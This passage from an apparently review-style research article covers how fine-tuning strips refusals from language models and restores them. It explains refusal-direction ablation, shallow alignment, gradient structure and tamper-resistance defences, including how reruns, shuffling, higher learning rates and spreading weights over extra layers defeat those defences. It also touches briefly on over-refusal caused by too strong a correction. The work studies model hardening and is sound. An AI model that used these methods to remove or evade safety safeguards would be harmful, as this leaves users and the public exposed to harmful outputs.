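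The effect of restoring refusals depended somewhat on which refusal Zhang and colleagues used. Their Llama 2 7B model had an attack success rate of 95.2% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and they restored it with single refusals on different subjects. A refusal about malware lowered the rate to 16.4%, one about tailored financial advice to 15.2%, and one about privacy to 1.2%. Three general refusals, each used alone, lowered it to between 0.0% and 0.3%. Even the least effective refusal prevented most harmful answers on other subjects, so restoration spreads across subjects much as the loss of refusals does.

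The selection algorithm also uses the original aligned model, harmful requests and data from the model's task, so counting only one example understates what it needs. But all three general refusals worked, which suggests that careful selection isn't essential.

### Comparing the two directions on one model

Experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat allow a rough comparison of the two directions.

| | Removing refusals | Restoring refusals |
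|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Qi and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| Distinct examples | 10 harmful | 1 refusal |
| Steps | 5 | 10 |
| Learning rate × steps | 0.00025 | 0.0002 |
| Share of harmful answers | 0.3% → 50.0% | 95.2% → 0.0% |

If both teams used a form of Adam and kept the learning rate constant, each weight could move about as far in both experiments. On these figures, restoring nearly all refusals took no more training than removing half of them. The comparison isn't exact, because the teams labelled answers differently and Zhang and colleagues started from a model that had been through a different run of harmful training.

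The comparison also doesn't prove that restoring refusals is easier than removing them, because nobody in these two studies ran the matching test of training the model on one harmful example for 10 steps. Russinovich and colleagues removed most refusals from several models with a single prompt, although they used reinforcement learning. One well-chosen example may be enough to remove refusals as well as to restore them.

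### Signs of a shift towards refusing

All three restored models in the earlier table ended with lower attack success rates than they had before any harmful training. Llama 3.1 8B gave only five fewer harmful answers than it had originally, but Mistral 7B gave 24 fewer (54, down from 78). Mistral's rate also ended below its original value in every other restoration Zhang and colleagues report, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

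A model that refuses more harmful requests than the original might also refuse more harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the restored models wrote database queries, solved mathematics problems, summarised conversations and answered general questions almost exactly as well as before restoration. But these are ordinary tasks, and over-refusal mainly affects harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

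Another of their experiments shows that too strong a correction does cause over-refusal. They computed a change in the weights from a refusal example, multiplied it by a chosen factor and added it directly to the weights, without training the model further. The model was Llama 2 7B, trained on SQL Create with 100 harmful examples. When the factor rose above about 0.8, the attack success rate dropped sharply to near zero. Above 1.2, the model refused too many harmless requests and its task score fell quickly. Only a narrow range of factors made it refuse reliably without refusing too much.

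When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of safety examples, refusals improved little and accuracy on the database task fell noticeably.

In the example selected from one public safety dataset, the user asks to hear something bad and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand. Training on this example brought Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 down to 0.0%, even though the reply mentions neither harm nor rules. The models may have learned only to turn requests away more often, with their existing ability to recognise harmful requests limiting which ones they turned away.

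In one comparison, the original Llama 3.1 8B refused a request about explosives and explained the physical and legal risks. The restored model gave a two-sentence refusal that closely followed the wording of its single training example. Both answers count as refusals when calculating the attack success rate, but the restored model had not recovered the original's fuller explanation.

### The argument that models resist alignment

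An earlier theory suggests that restoring refusals should be difficult. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that a language model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity, by analogy with a stretched spring.

Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A model that gives a passage a high probability can store it in fewer bits, so the compression rate measures how well the model fits a dataset. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, the theory predicts that the loss of fit to each older dataset is inversely proportional to its size:

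size of dataset × loss of fit ≈ the same for every dataset

If the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The model would therefore lose its alignment long before it lost what it had learned in pretraining.

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions, the first being that training a model back towards its pretrained state should be easier than training it away from that state. They fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets, saved each model at three stages and collected answers from each saved version. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and later versions on earlier versions' answers. In all 27 comparisons, training on the earlier version's answers gave the lower loss. On the safety data, the difference in loss ranged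 from 0.3% to 17%.

However, these losses are for different texts. A version from early in training might write answers that are easier to predict, which would lower the loss for any model trained on them. The results fit the theory but don't directly show that moving back takes fewer examples.

The second test more closely resembled safety collapse. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. In further experiments, the initial decline was also steeper for larger Qwen models and for TinyLlama versions with more pretraining.

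*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this to a pull back toward the pretrained state, which is stronger in models that alignment has moved further from it. The paper also extends the theory from whole datasets to individual examples. If the theory is right, more alignment training might not increase the number of harmful examples needed to remove a model's refusals.

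Zhang and colleagues' results are harder to explain with this theory. If the pull of pretraining were overwhelming, training on a single refusal shouldn't restore a collapsed model's refusals, since refusing moves the model away from pretraining again. One possible answer is that the 100 harmful examples are themselves a tiny dataset compared with the original alignment data. By the spring analogy, the model should lose what it learned from them first and return to refusing. But then almost any further training should restore refusals, including benign training, which usually weakens them in an aligned model.

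Ji and colleagues started with base models, which they aligned using at most 10,000 safe examples, while Zhang and colleagues restored chat models that developers had already aligned. The theorem is also a poor guide to the effect of training order, because it treats the model as trained on all the datasets together. Ji and colleagues note that they did not test elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment, and they did not try to restore a collapsed model.

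### Realignment that worked less well

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues found refusals harder to restore than to remove. They trained models on 390 harmful examples, then realigned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with samples from two public datasets, safe-rlhf (950 examples) and hh-rlhf (500). Each realignment example contains a request, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. For methods that learn from single answers, such as LoRA training with the ordinary loss, they used only the preferred answer.

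Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 35% of the test questions before any harmful training and to 74% after harmful LoRA training. With the 500 hh-rlhf examples, four of the six realignment methods lowered the rate by at most 20 points, which left it above 53%. The safe-rlhf set worked better, perhaps because it was larger and covered 19 categories of harm instead of 10.

The most effective realignment method overall was direct preference optimisation (DPO), although it was not the best for models collapsed with LoRA or its compressed variant QLoRA. For each request x, DPO minimises

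−log σ( β log[π(y_c|x) / π₀(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x) / π₀(y_r|x)] )

Here y_c is the preferred answer, y_r the rejected one, π the model in training and π₀ its starting version. The constant β scales the comparison, and σ again maps a number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that training with this loss generalises better than imitating each preferred answer word for word. It also lowered Llama 3.1's general ability more than the other methods usually did.

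Realignment sometimes made a model less safe. Ordinary LoRA training on harmful examples had barely affected Gemma 2, but subsequent realignment with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO increased its unsafe answers. The realignment data may explain this, because a preferred answer only has to be safer than the rejected one and need not be a refusal. A model that already refuses almost every harmful request could therefore learn to answer more often.

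In a later experiment, the researchers reused the 390 harmful requests but made a refusal the preferred answer to each, which worked better than either public dataset. Together with the success of a single refusal in *Safety at One Shot*, this suggests that a few clear refusals can restore a model's refusals more effectively than hundreds of examples of generally better behaviour. The studies used different training settings and measures, so comparing them can't show exactly how much the type of example matters.

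### Harmful training after restoration

Restored refusals are less useful if further harmful training removes them just as easily. Zhang, Li and colleagues alternated harmful training and realignment on Llama 3.1 8B for five rounds, using ORPO for both. With safe-rlhf, the model gave fewer unsafe answers after later rounds of harmful training than after earlier ones, but it gave more after later rounds of realignment. Its general ability declined modestly.

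The same pattern appeared when both directions used the same 390 requests, with only the preferred and rejected answers swapped. Reversing the training data therefore didn't return the model to its earlier state. With hh-rlhf, the first realignment lowered the share of unsafe answers from 74% to 63%, but in later rounds the share settled near 77% and neither kind of training changed it much.

The model became somewhat more resistant to harmful training over the rounds, but it also became harder to realign. Each harmful round used all 390 examples, far more than it takes to make an original model's refusals collapse, so the results don't show whether fewer would have been enough for a model whose refusals had been restored.

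Zhang and colleagues did not train their restored models on harmful data again. Their results show that refusals can return after 10 steps on one example, but not whether those refusals withstand further harmful training as well as the original ones. A direct test would train original and restored copies of the same model on 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 harmful examples at identical settings. If the restored copies lost their refusals after fewer examples, they would be more fragile than their attack success rates suggest.

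## Why so little training is enough

A few update steps can remove most of a model's refusals, and a few more can bring them back. This suggests that the model can already both refuse and comply, and that a small difference determines which it does. Such quick changes would be surprising if refusing and complying relied on separate knowledge that each took long training to build.

### A simple model of the collapse

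Suppose that each harmful request has a margin, the log-odds that the model refuses it:

margin = log( probability of refusing / probability of complying )

At a margin of 6, the model is about 400 times as likely to refuse as to comply. At 0, the two are equally likely. If the model always takes the likelier option, it refuses every request with a margin above 0. If each training step also lowers every request's margin by the same amount, regardless of topic, the refusal rate is the share of requests whose margins are still above 0.

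The following numbers are illustrative and not fitted to any experiment. The margins follow a bell curve with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and each training step lowers every margin by 1.

| Steps | Average margin | Refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 84.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 8 | −2 | 15.9 |
| 10 | −4 | 2.3 |
| 12 | −6 | 0.1 |

Every step is the same size, but the first two remove only about two percentage points of refusals, while steps 5 and 6 remove 34. The curve starts flat because few requests have margins close to zero, and it levels off when almost no refusals remain. With an average margin of 3 instead of 6, the first step alone would remove nine points, and the curve would not start flat. Whether a model shows a threshold dose could therefore depend on how large its smallest refusal margins were before the harmful training.

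The same model also explains how refusals can be restored, since raising every margin by the same amount reverses the loss. Refusals can fail on some subjects before others because the margins for those subjects may start lower. But the model assumes that one update moves the margins of all requests together. Most proposed causes of safety collapse are attempts to explain why the margins move together and why they move so far.

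In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 experiment, in batches of 64. The attack success rate was 1.5% before training, 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. If the margins followed a bell curve, their average fell by 1.41 standard deviations in the first two steps, 1.48 in the next two and 0.45 in the last two. The first four steps fit the assumption of equal shifts well. The shift may have slowed later because gradients shrank as the model learned its examples, or because the judge would never count some answers as harmful.

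Two batches of 64 are enough to cover all 100 examples, so the model had probably trained on every example by the end of the second step. If so, the entire rise from 22.4% to 87.9% came from repeating the same examples.

### The first words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues attribute the collapse to "shallow safety alignment", meaning that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

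p(answer) = p(first token) × p(second token, given the first) × …

In the extreme case, safety training lowers the first factor to zero and leaves all the others at one. The harmful answer then has a probability of zero, but raising that factor alone brings the whole answer back.

Aligned models open their refusals in similar ways. On the 330 test requests, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had evidently learned in pretraining how a text that opens with a refusal usually continues, so safety training only had to supply the opening.

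Safety training also gives the model little practice at refusing later in an answer. Annotators write answers that refuse from the first word, rather than harmful answers that turn into refusals halfway through. In reinforcement learning, if a model nearly always opens with a refusal, the reward model has few chances to penalise it for continuing a harmful answer.

When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained an aligned model on harmful examples, the loss and gradients were much larger for the first few tokens of the response than for later ones. The model's predictions also changed most at those positions. To test whether this change was necessary, they added a penalty that kept the predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's. After training on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate of Llama 2 7B Chat was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. For Gemma 1.1 7B,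 the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. Removing refusals therefore depended largely on changing the predictions for the opening tokens, at least at the settings they used. Goel and colleagues later found the penalty much less effective at higher learning rates.

Shallow alignment helps explain why a few steps are enough, because only a few predictions have to change and their gradients are large. It also explains why the loss of refusals spreads across subjects, since refusals about fraud and weapons both open with "I cannot". The same account explains why a single example of a refusal can restore many others. It doesn't explain why adapters of very low rank can remove refusals, or why some subjects keep more of their refusals.

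Shallowness does not seem to be the whole cause, because deeper alignment does not prevent the loss of refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ordinary instructions and 256 examples in which a refusal could follow up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the retrained one. Harmful fine-tuning still removed the retrained model's refusals, although attacks succeeded less often in several cases. A likely reason is that harmful examples train the model on every token of the answer, so they also weaken refusals that come later.

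Alignment depth also varies with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a staged version on three models. The staged version increased the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models were less likely to continue a harmful opening.

Even when a model's refusals are shallow, its internal state can still carry information about harm later in an answer, including when the model no longer acts on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that inserts the markers for the assistant's turn partway through an answer and reads the model's internal state at those markers. Harmful answers became easier to distinguish from harmless ones as the answers grew longer.

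### One direction for refusing

For each token, a language model's layers pass along a list of numbers called the residual stream. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued that refusals depend on a single direction in the space of these lists. Their method compares the model's average internal state on harmful and harmless requests at several layers and token positions. Each difference is a candidate direction, and the researchers keep the one whose removal suppresses refusals most. They then change each weight matrix W that writes to the stream:

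W′ = W − r rᵀ W

Here r is the chosen direction, scaled to length 1. After the change, the matrix's output has no component along r. In two dimensions, with r along the first axis, an output of (3, 2) would become (0, 2). The method needs example requests to find r, but no training.

The subtracted term, r(rᵀW), has rank 1, so a rank-1 LoRA adapter on the same matrices could make the same change. If one direction controls most refusals, even the smallest adapter has enough capacity to remove them. A shared direction would also explain why refusals on unrelated subjects disappear together.

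Halloran compared this method with fine-tuning on three instruction-tuned models and three reasoning models. The fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, and 2% of them were harmful requests combined with jailbreak wording. The table gives the percentage of StrongREJECT requests that each model refused.

| Model | Original | Direction removed | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99.4 | 38.7 | 24.6 |
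| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4 | 9.9 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.5 | 22.4 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 81.2 | 70.6 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45.4 | 26.2 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 39.3 | 26.5 | 28.8 |

Each method removed more refusals than the other on three of the six models. Relative to the original refusal rate, removing the direction lowered refusals by an average of 74.4% in the instruction-tuned models and 29.3% in the reasoning models, while fine-tuning lowered them by 62.3% and 45.3%. In the reasoning models, the average fall was only 14 percentage points for removing the direction and 27 for fine-tuning, partly because two of the three models refused fewer than half the requests to begin with.

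The reasoning version of Qwen3 4B refused 34.8% of requests after fine-tuning, but 70.6% after this one direction was deleted. If fine-tuning worked only by disabling the direction, it shouldn't remove so many more refusals than the deletion. The model's refusals may depend on more than one direction. The method for finding the direction may also have picked a poor one, because it uses the model's state just after the request, while a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

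The deletion left Llama 3.1 8B's instruction-following score almost unchanged, at 80.3, while fine-tuning cut it by more than half. Some of this drop may have come from the fine-tuning data, which was mostly book passages.

Deleting a direction can show that refusals need it, but not that they need nothing else. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* found that signals for particular subjects could trigger refusals even without the part they shared. Deleting the refusal direction also doesn't show why training on ten harmful examples would find that direction within five steps.

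### The gradient of a refusal

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues tried to explain why a single refusal can restore a collapsed model. Their explanation starts with the gradient, which for each weight matrix is another matrix of the same shape. A singular value decomposition splits that matrix into rank-1 pieces, ordered by size. The share of the gradient in the k largest pieces is

share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

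where σᵢ is the size of the i-th piece. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can have up to 4,096 pieces. For safety examples, the largest 20 held 86% of the gradient in Llama 2 7B, 92% in Llama 3.1 8B, 94% in Mistral 7B and 95% in Qwen2.5 7B.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the main directions in one refusal's gradient with those in the average gradient over their whole safety set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap for three general refusals was between 0.75 and 0.94. One refusal therefore pushes the weights in much the same directions as hundreds do. The researchers also restored refusals by adding only the largest pieces to the weights. According to the main text, 20 pieces are enough, while an appendix reports that 50 nearly matched the original refusal rate.

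They also derived a limit on the number of steps that restoration needs:

steps ≤ constant × r × (ℓ/μ) × log(initial excess loss / final excess loss)

Here r is the effective rank of the loss curvature, ℓ is an upper limit on the curvature, and μ relates the size of the gradient to the remaining loss. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, which fits the finding that Llama 2 models of all sizes recovered equally fast. But the proof assumes that the curvature has low rank, and Zhang and colleagues don't estimate all the constants. The formula therefore can't predict whether restoration will take ten steps or a thousand.

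The same few directions can also explain the loss of refusals only if the harmful gradient uses them with the opposite sign. Zhang and colleagues describe the two gradients as nearly opposite but do not report the angle between them.

The low rank is also less remarkable than it sounds. The gradient of a weight matrix for a single example is a sum of rank-1 terms, one for each token, so any short example has a low-rank gradient, whatever its content. To show that safety is special, researchers would need to compare safety examples with other kinds of data.

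*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared safety examples with science questions using the Fisher information matrix, which combines the gradients of many examples to show which changes in the weights affect the model's predictions most. The strongest direction held 49% of the measured total for 100 safety examples, compared with 27% for 100 science questions. The estimated number of important directions was 8 for safety and 11 for science. Both were concentrated in a few directions, though safety was more so. Some of the difference may come from the data, since refusals resemble one another much more than answers to science questions do.

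These results support the idea that a low-rank change can restore refusals, and they help explain why one example is enough. They are weaker evidence that safety has a subspace separate from the model's other abilities.

### How benign training reaches refusals

Fine-tuning on benign, unrelated tasks weakens refusals. If refusals depend on only a few directions, the updates from this training can't be random. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, calculated that a random update to a model with n weights and d sensitive directions would put about d/n of its squared length into those directions. For 20 directions and 7 billion weights, that is about three billionths, which is too small to explain the weakening.

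Springer and colleagues explain this with the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the loss of alignment is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F is the Fisher information matrix for the aligned behaviour. Harmful examples push the weights along sensitive directions from the first step. The movement along them grows in proportion to training time t, so the damage grows with t². Benign training may start at right angles to the sensitive directions, but its own direction changes as the weights move. The movement along the sensitive directions then grows with t² and the damage with at least t⁴. Doubling a short run would multiply the damage by about 4 with harmful data and by at least 16 with benign data.

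Harmful data would lower the margins by steady amounts, and benign data by increasing amounts. With benign training, the refusal rate would therefore stay flat for longer, then fall in a way that could look sudden even though the underlying change was smooth.

The fourth-power law applies only early in training, and it assumes that the original model fits its alignment data perfectly. It also describes the probability of aligned answers, not the refusal rate. The paper's main experiments tested other parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets and measured how much the weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the overlap was clearly higher for harmful examples and for bad medical and financial advice than for ordinary tasks. It was not clearly higher for 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their similarity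 to harmful data, although training on these also damaged safety. With LoRA, the overlap was less clearly related to harmfulness. LoRA can remove refusals about as thoroughly as full fine-tuning, so the overlap can't yet explain safety collapse in general.

Another theory is that benign data weakens refusals through a minority of examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on different sets of 100 Alpaca examples. The attack success rate was 76.2% with a random set and 52.7% or 66.7% with the examples that conflicted least, depending on the measure of conflict. Conflicting gradients made the damage worse in this model, but it lost many of its refusals even when trained on the least conflicting examples.

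### Whether the refusal is still there

Guo and colleagues propose that safety training teaches the model to connect its recognition of harm to a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this connection. To test this, they subtracted the model's highest score for a compliance word from its highest score for a refusal word at the first position of the answer, a measure close to the margin in the simple model. The aligned model's average margin was positive at the last layer. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose from layer to layer, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the margin never became positive.

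The model therefore still produced a signal to refuse, but a stronger signal to comply outweighed it, so a small shift would be enough to restore refusals. Ten safety examples lowered the attack success rate to 0% after training on 100 benign examples, and 50 safety examples did so after training on 5,000 benign examples.

Two of the other arguments for this account are weaker. In one, the researchers copied the aligned model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of the margin, and concluded that the final layer was the main cause of the change. But the final-layer state almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore the margin even if the damage had occurred in earlier layers.

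In one study, researchers made a fine-tuned model begin its answers with a refusal phrase, which lowered its attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. They took this as a sign that the model's knowledge of safety had survived the fine-tuning. However, Qi, Panda and colleagues found a similar effect in base models that had never had safety training.

Full fine-tuning on 100 benign Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 6.2% to 75.4% and lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0. This attack success rate is much higher than most others reported for benign data, so the results may depend heavily on the training settings. With LoRA, the attack success rate was only 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000. So LoRA may limit the side effects of a short benign run, though it offers little protection against harmful examples.

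None of these accounts predicts how many harmful examples a particular model can withstand. Researchers could try to predict this by measuring a margin like the one Guo and colleagues measured, for each test request, before training and again after the first few steps. If the margins all fell by similar amounts, those measurements should predict the rest of the curve. If they fell by very different amounts, the assumption of a shared shift would be wrong.

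### Similar examples

The shift may also depend on how similar the training examples are to one another. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* sorted Alpaca into 20 groups by the model's internal representations. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 examples from a group of requests for lists raised its harmfulness score to 56.3%. The score was 40.7% after training on 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their similarity to harmful data, and 75.0% after training on 100 harmful examples. Similar examples may push the weights in the same direction, so their effects add up instead of cancelling out. This would help explain why the same number of examples can do very different amounts of damage.

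The same study tested whether refusals are more fragile when the safety data resembles the later fine-tuning data. The researchers aligned base models themselves, using safety examples either similar or dissimilar to the later task. Choosing dissimilar examples reduced harmfulness by up to 10.33%. This effect is small compared with the collapse caused by 100 harmful examples, so similarity between the two datasets is probably not the main cause of that collapse.

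## How much more training a hardened model withstands

If a small change to the weights is enough to remove refusals, developers can try to make that change harder to produce. They can harden the model before release or restrict what a customer's fine-tuning can do to it. The best measure of either defence is how much extra harmful training it takes to remove the model's refusals.

### Defences as shifts of the curve

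A defence can change a dose-response curve in two ways. It can move the curve to higher doses, so that the same collapse takes more training, or it can lower the plateau, so that some refusals survive any dose. The size of a move is

shift = dose needed with the defence / dose needed without it

where both doses produce the same loss of refusals. Suppose an ordinary model loses half its refusals after 10 harmful examples and nearly all of them after 100. A defence with a shift of 20 would raise those doses to 200 and 2,000. An experimenter who tested only 10 examples would find the defended model almost undamaged, while one who tested only 2,000 would find no benefit at all. Each would have measured one point. *RefusalGuard*, for example, reports attack success rates close to those of the original aligned models, but its test with 10 harmful examples can't show what would happen with 100.

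The number of steps also depends on the learning rate. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned an undefended Llama 3.1 8B on harmful answers until its harmfulness score passed 60%. This took 293 steps at the lowest learning rate they tried and 40, about a seventh as many, at a rate 30 times as high. An undefended GPT-OSS 20B trained with LoRA took between 193 and 580 steps over a tenfold range of learning rates. A defence tested only at a low learning rate could therefore appear effective just because the training was slow.

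### Three ways to harden a model

One approach is to damage the internal representations that harmful training would build on. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, trained Llama 2 7B Chat to minimise

loss on harmless text + α × (distance of harmful representations from noise) − β × (loss on harmful text)

The first term preserves the model's ordinary abilities. The second pushes its activations on harmful text towards random noise, layer by layer, and the third makes it worse at predicting that text. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms. On this view, ordinary safety training leaves the harmful representations in place and only teaches the model to bypass them, so fine-tuning can recover them quickly.

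The researchers then trained the hardened model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. The table shows average harmfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the lowest and highest of these rates. Vaccine is an earlier defence meant to stop a model's internal representations from drifting.

| Defence | 1,000 examples, lowest rate | 10,000 examples, lowest rate | 1,000 examples, highest rate | 10,000 examples, highest rate |
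|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Extra refusal training | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Vaccine | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Representation Noising | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Vaccine gave some protection against the weakest attack and none against the others. Extra training on refusals to 10,000 harmful questions, the usual kind of safety data, did not help this model at all. With Representation Noising, the harmfulness score after 10,000 examples was still far below the undefended model's score after 1,000 at the same learning rate, which implies that the defended model needs more than ten times as many examples to reach the same score.

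A second approach trains the model against simulated tampering. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a two-stage method called TAR. The first stage installs a safeguard, for instance by scrambling the model's representations of hazardous knowledge. The second repeatedly simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives them. The paper's published abstract claims resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. A later study of durability describes the claim as resistance to up to 5,000 steps, tested with 28 attacks that mostly varied the training settings. These results mainly concern knowledge about weapons. TAR also has a version for refusals, but its reported benefit was marginal.

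The third approach leaves dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied this to open-weight models. Filtering doesn't protect the model's refusals. A filtered model might stop refusing after a few dozen harmful examples, like any other, but its answers on the filtered subject would be poor.

### Repeating the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the attacks on the hardened models that the developers of Representation Noising and TAR had released. For Representation Noising, they kept the original code, data, settings and harmfulness classifier. Their only change was to shuffle the training examples, which the original experiment had presented in a fixed order.

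Without shuffling, the replication matched the published result. With shuffling, each attack was run five times, and at two of the three learning rates the worst run left the hardened model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 7B Chat given the same training. TAR's safeguard also failed with different random seeds under nearly the original conditions.

Averages understate the risk, because an attacker can repeat the training and keep the most harmful model. If a single run has a 30% chance of breaking a defence, at least one of five independent runs will do so 83% of the time. The original Representation Noising experiment measured a case favourable to the defence, though its published figures were within the range of the repeat runs.

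Other small changes also altered the results, such as switching training software while keeping the same settings, adjusting the settings slightly, or using a different prompt format in the test. Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims to the attacks they have tested. They compare this with the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for a model would give the number of training steps, the range of learning rates and the number of repeat runs.

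A safeguard that survives further training may still have reduced the model's general ability too much. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measured models every 100 steps during 500 steps of training on hazardous material, because tests at the start and end can't distinguish a model that fails at step 50 from one that lasts until step 400. At each check, it multiplied safety, the share of hazardous biology questions the model got wrong, by general ability, and it combined the products over the whole run.

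The TAR model came last of 11, averaging 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for general ability. That safety score means it answered about 8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Guessing among four options would get about 25% right, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer. A model hardened by a different method, latent adversarial training, scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1 8B. That difference is too small to be meaningful, given only 100 questions per test and slightly different base models.

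### Steps to harm across learning rates

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* compared hardened models by the number of training steps they needed to reach 60% on a test of hazardous biology knowledge. The table gives averages over three seeds. Learning rates are multiples of the lowest one tested, and a dash means there is no result at that rate.

| Model | Lowest rate | 5 times | 10 times | 30 times |
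|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge removed, no further hardening | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| Representation Noising | not within 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | not within 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | – | – | not within 510 | 126 |

At the lowest learning rate, Representation Noising and TAR both look durable, since neither reached 60% in 510 steps. At five times that rate, both reached it within about 130 steps. The filtered model stayed below 60% the longest, even though it started closer to it, with 41% of answers correct compared with 20% for the model in the first row. It is also a different base model that learns slowly at low rates, so some of its advantage may not come from filtering.

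This test measures whether the model recovers knowledge, not whether it stops refusing. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues report that TAR and Representation Noising also failed under harmful fine-tuning when the learning rate varied.

### Slowing convergence

The same paper offers a theory of what such defences can achieve. Its starting point is a standard result about how fast training converges. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the best methods that use only gradients come within ε of the lowest loss after about

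steps ≈ √( 2 L D² / ε )

where L is the greatest curvature of the loss and D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. A defender who wants to slow harmful training can try to raise D or L. Fine-tuning usually has to move the weights only a short way, which leaves little scope for raising D, so the researchers concentrate on curvature.

Their method, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing what the model computes. For example, it might replace a multiplication by 2 with a multiplication by 2,000 and then by 0.001. The output stays the same, but changing the second number by 0.00001 now changes the combined factor by 0.02, 2,000 times as much as the same change to the original 2. Learning rates that used to be stable now overshoot, and rates low enough to be stable make updates too small to have any effect. In a real model, SpecDef scales up the largest components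 of a few weight matrices and inserts extra layers to compensate.

With a multiplier of one million, Llama 3.1 8B broke down, meaning its perplexity doubled, within 10 steps of harmful fine-tuning in every run at all five learning rates. Its harmfulness score was between 2% and 4%. Before any attack, its scores on ordinary benchmarks had changed by at most about one point. The experiment counts the breakdown as a successful defence, but the attacker ends up with a broken model rather than one that keeps refusing for longer.

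SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, although one of Rosati, Wehner and colleagues' conditions for a successful defence was that the model should remain trainable on harmless data. A weak version can also speed up harmful fine-tuning. With a multiplier of 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, the average number of steps fell from 293 to 33 and the final harmfulness score averaged 67%, although at least one run broke down. The higher curvature means each update changes the output more, which speeds up learning as long as the updates don't overshoot.

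The paper then proves a limit on this kind of defence. Under common assumptions about the network, the only way to raise the curvature without bound is through the weight matrices. An attacker who understands the defence can spread the enlarged values over additional layers. If the largest value is M and the attacker uses k layers in place of each one, it falls to

M^(1/k)

If the defender's multiplier, M, is one million, it falls to 100 when k is 3. The attacker's model grows only in proportion to k, so the defender has to increase M many times over to make the attacker use a modestly larger model. In an experiment on a model with 360 million parameters, increasing M a hundredfold raised the size the attacker needed from about 4 times the defended model to about 10 times.

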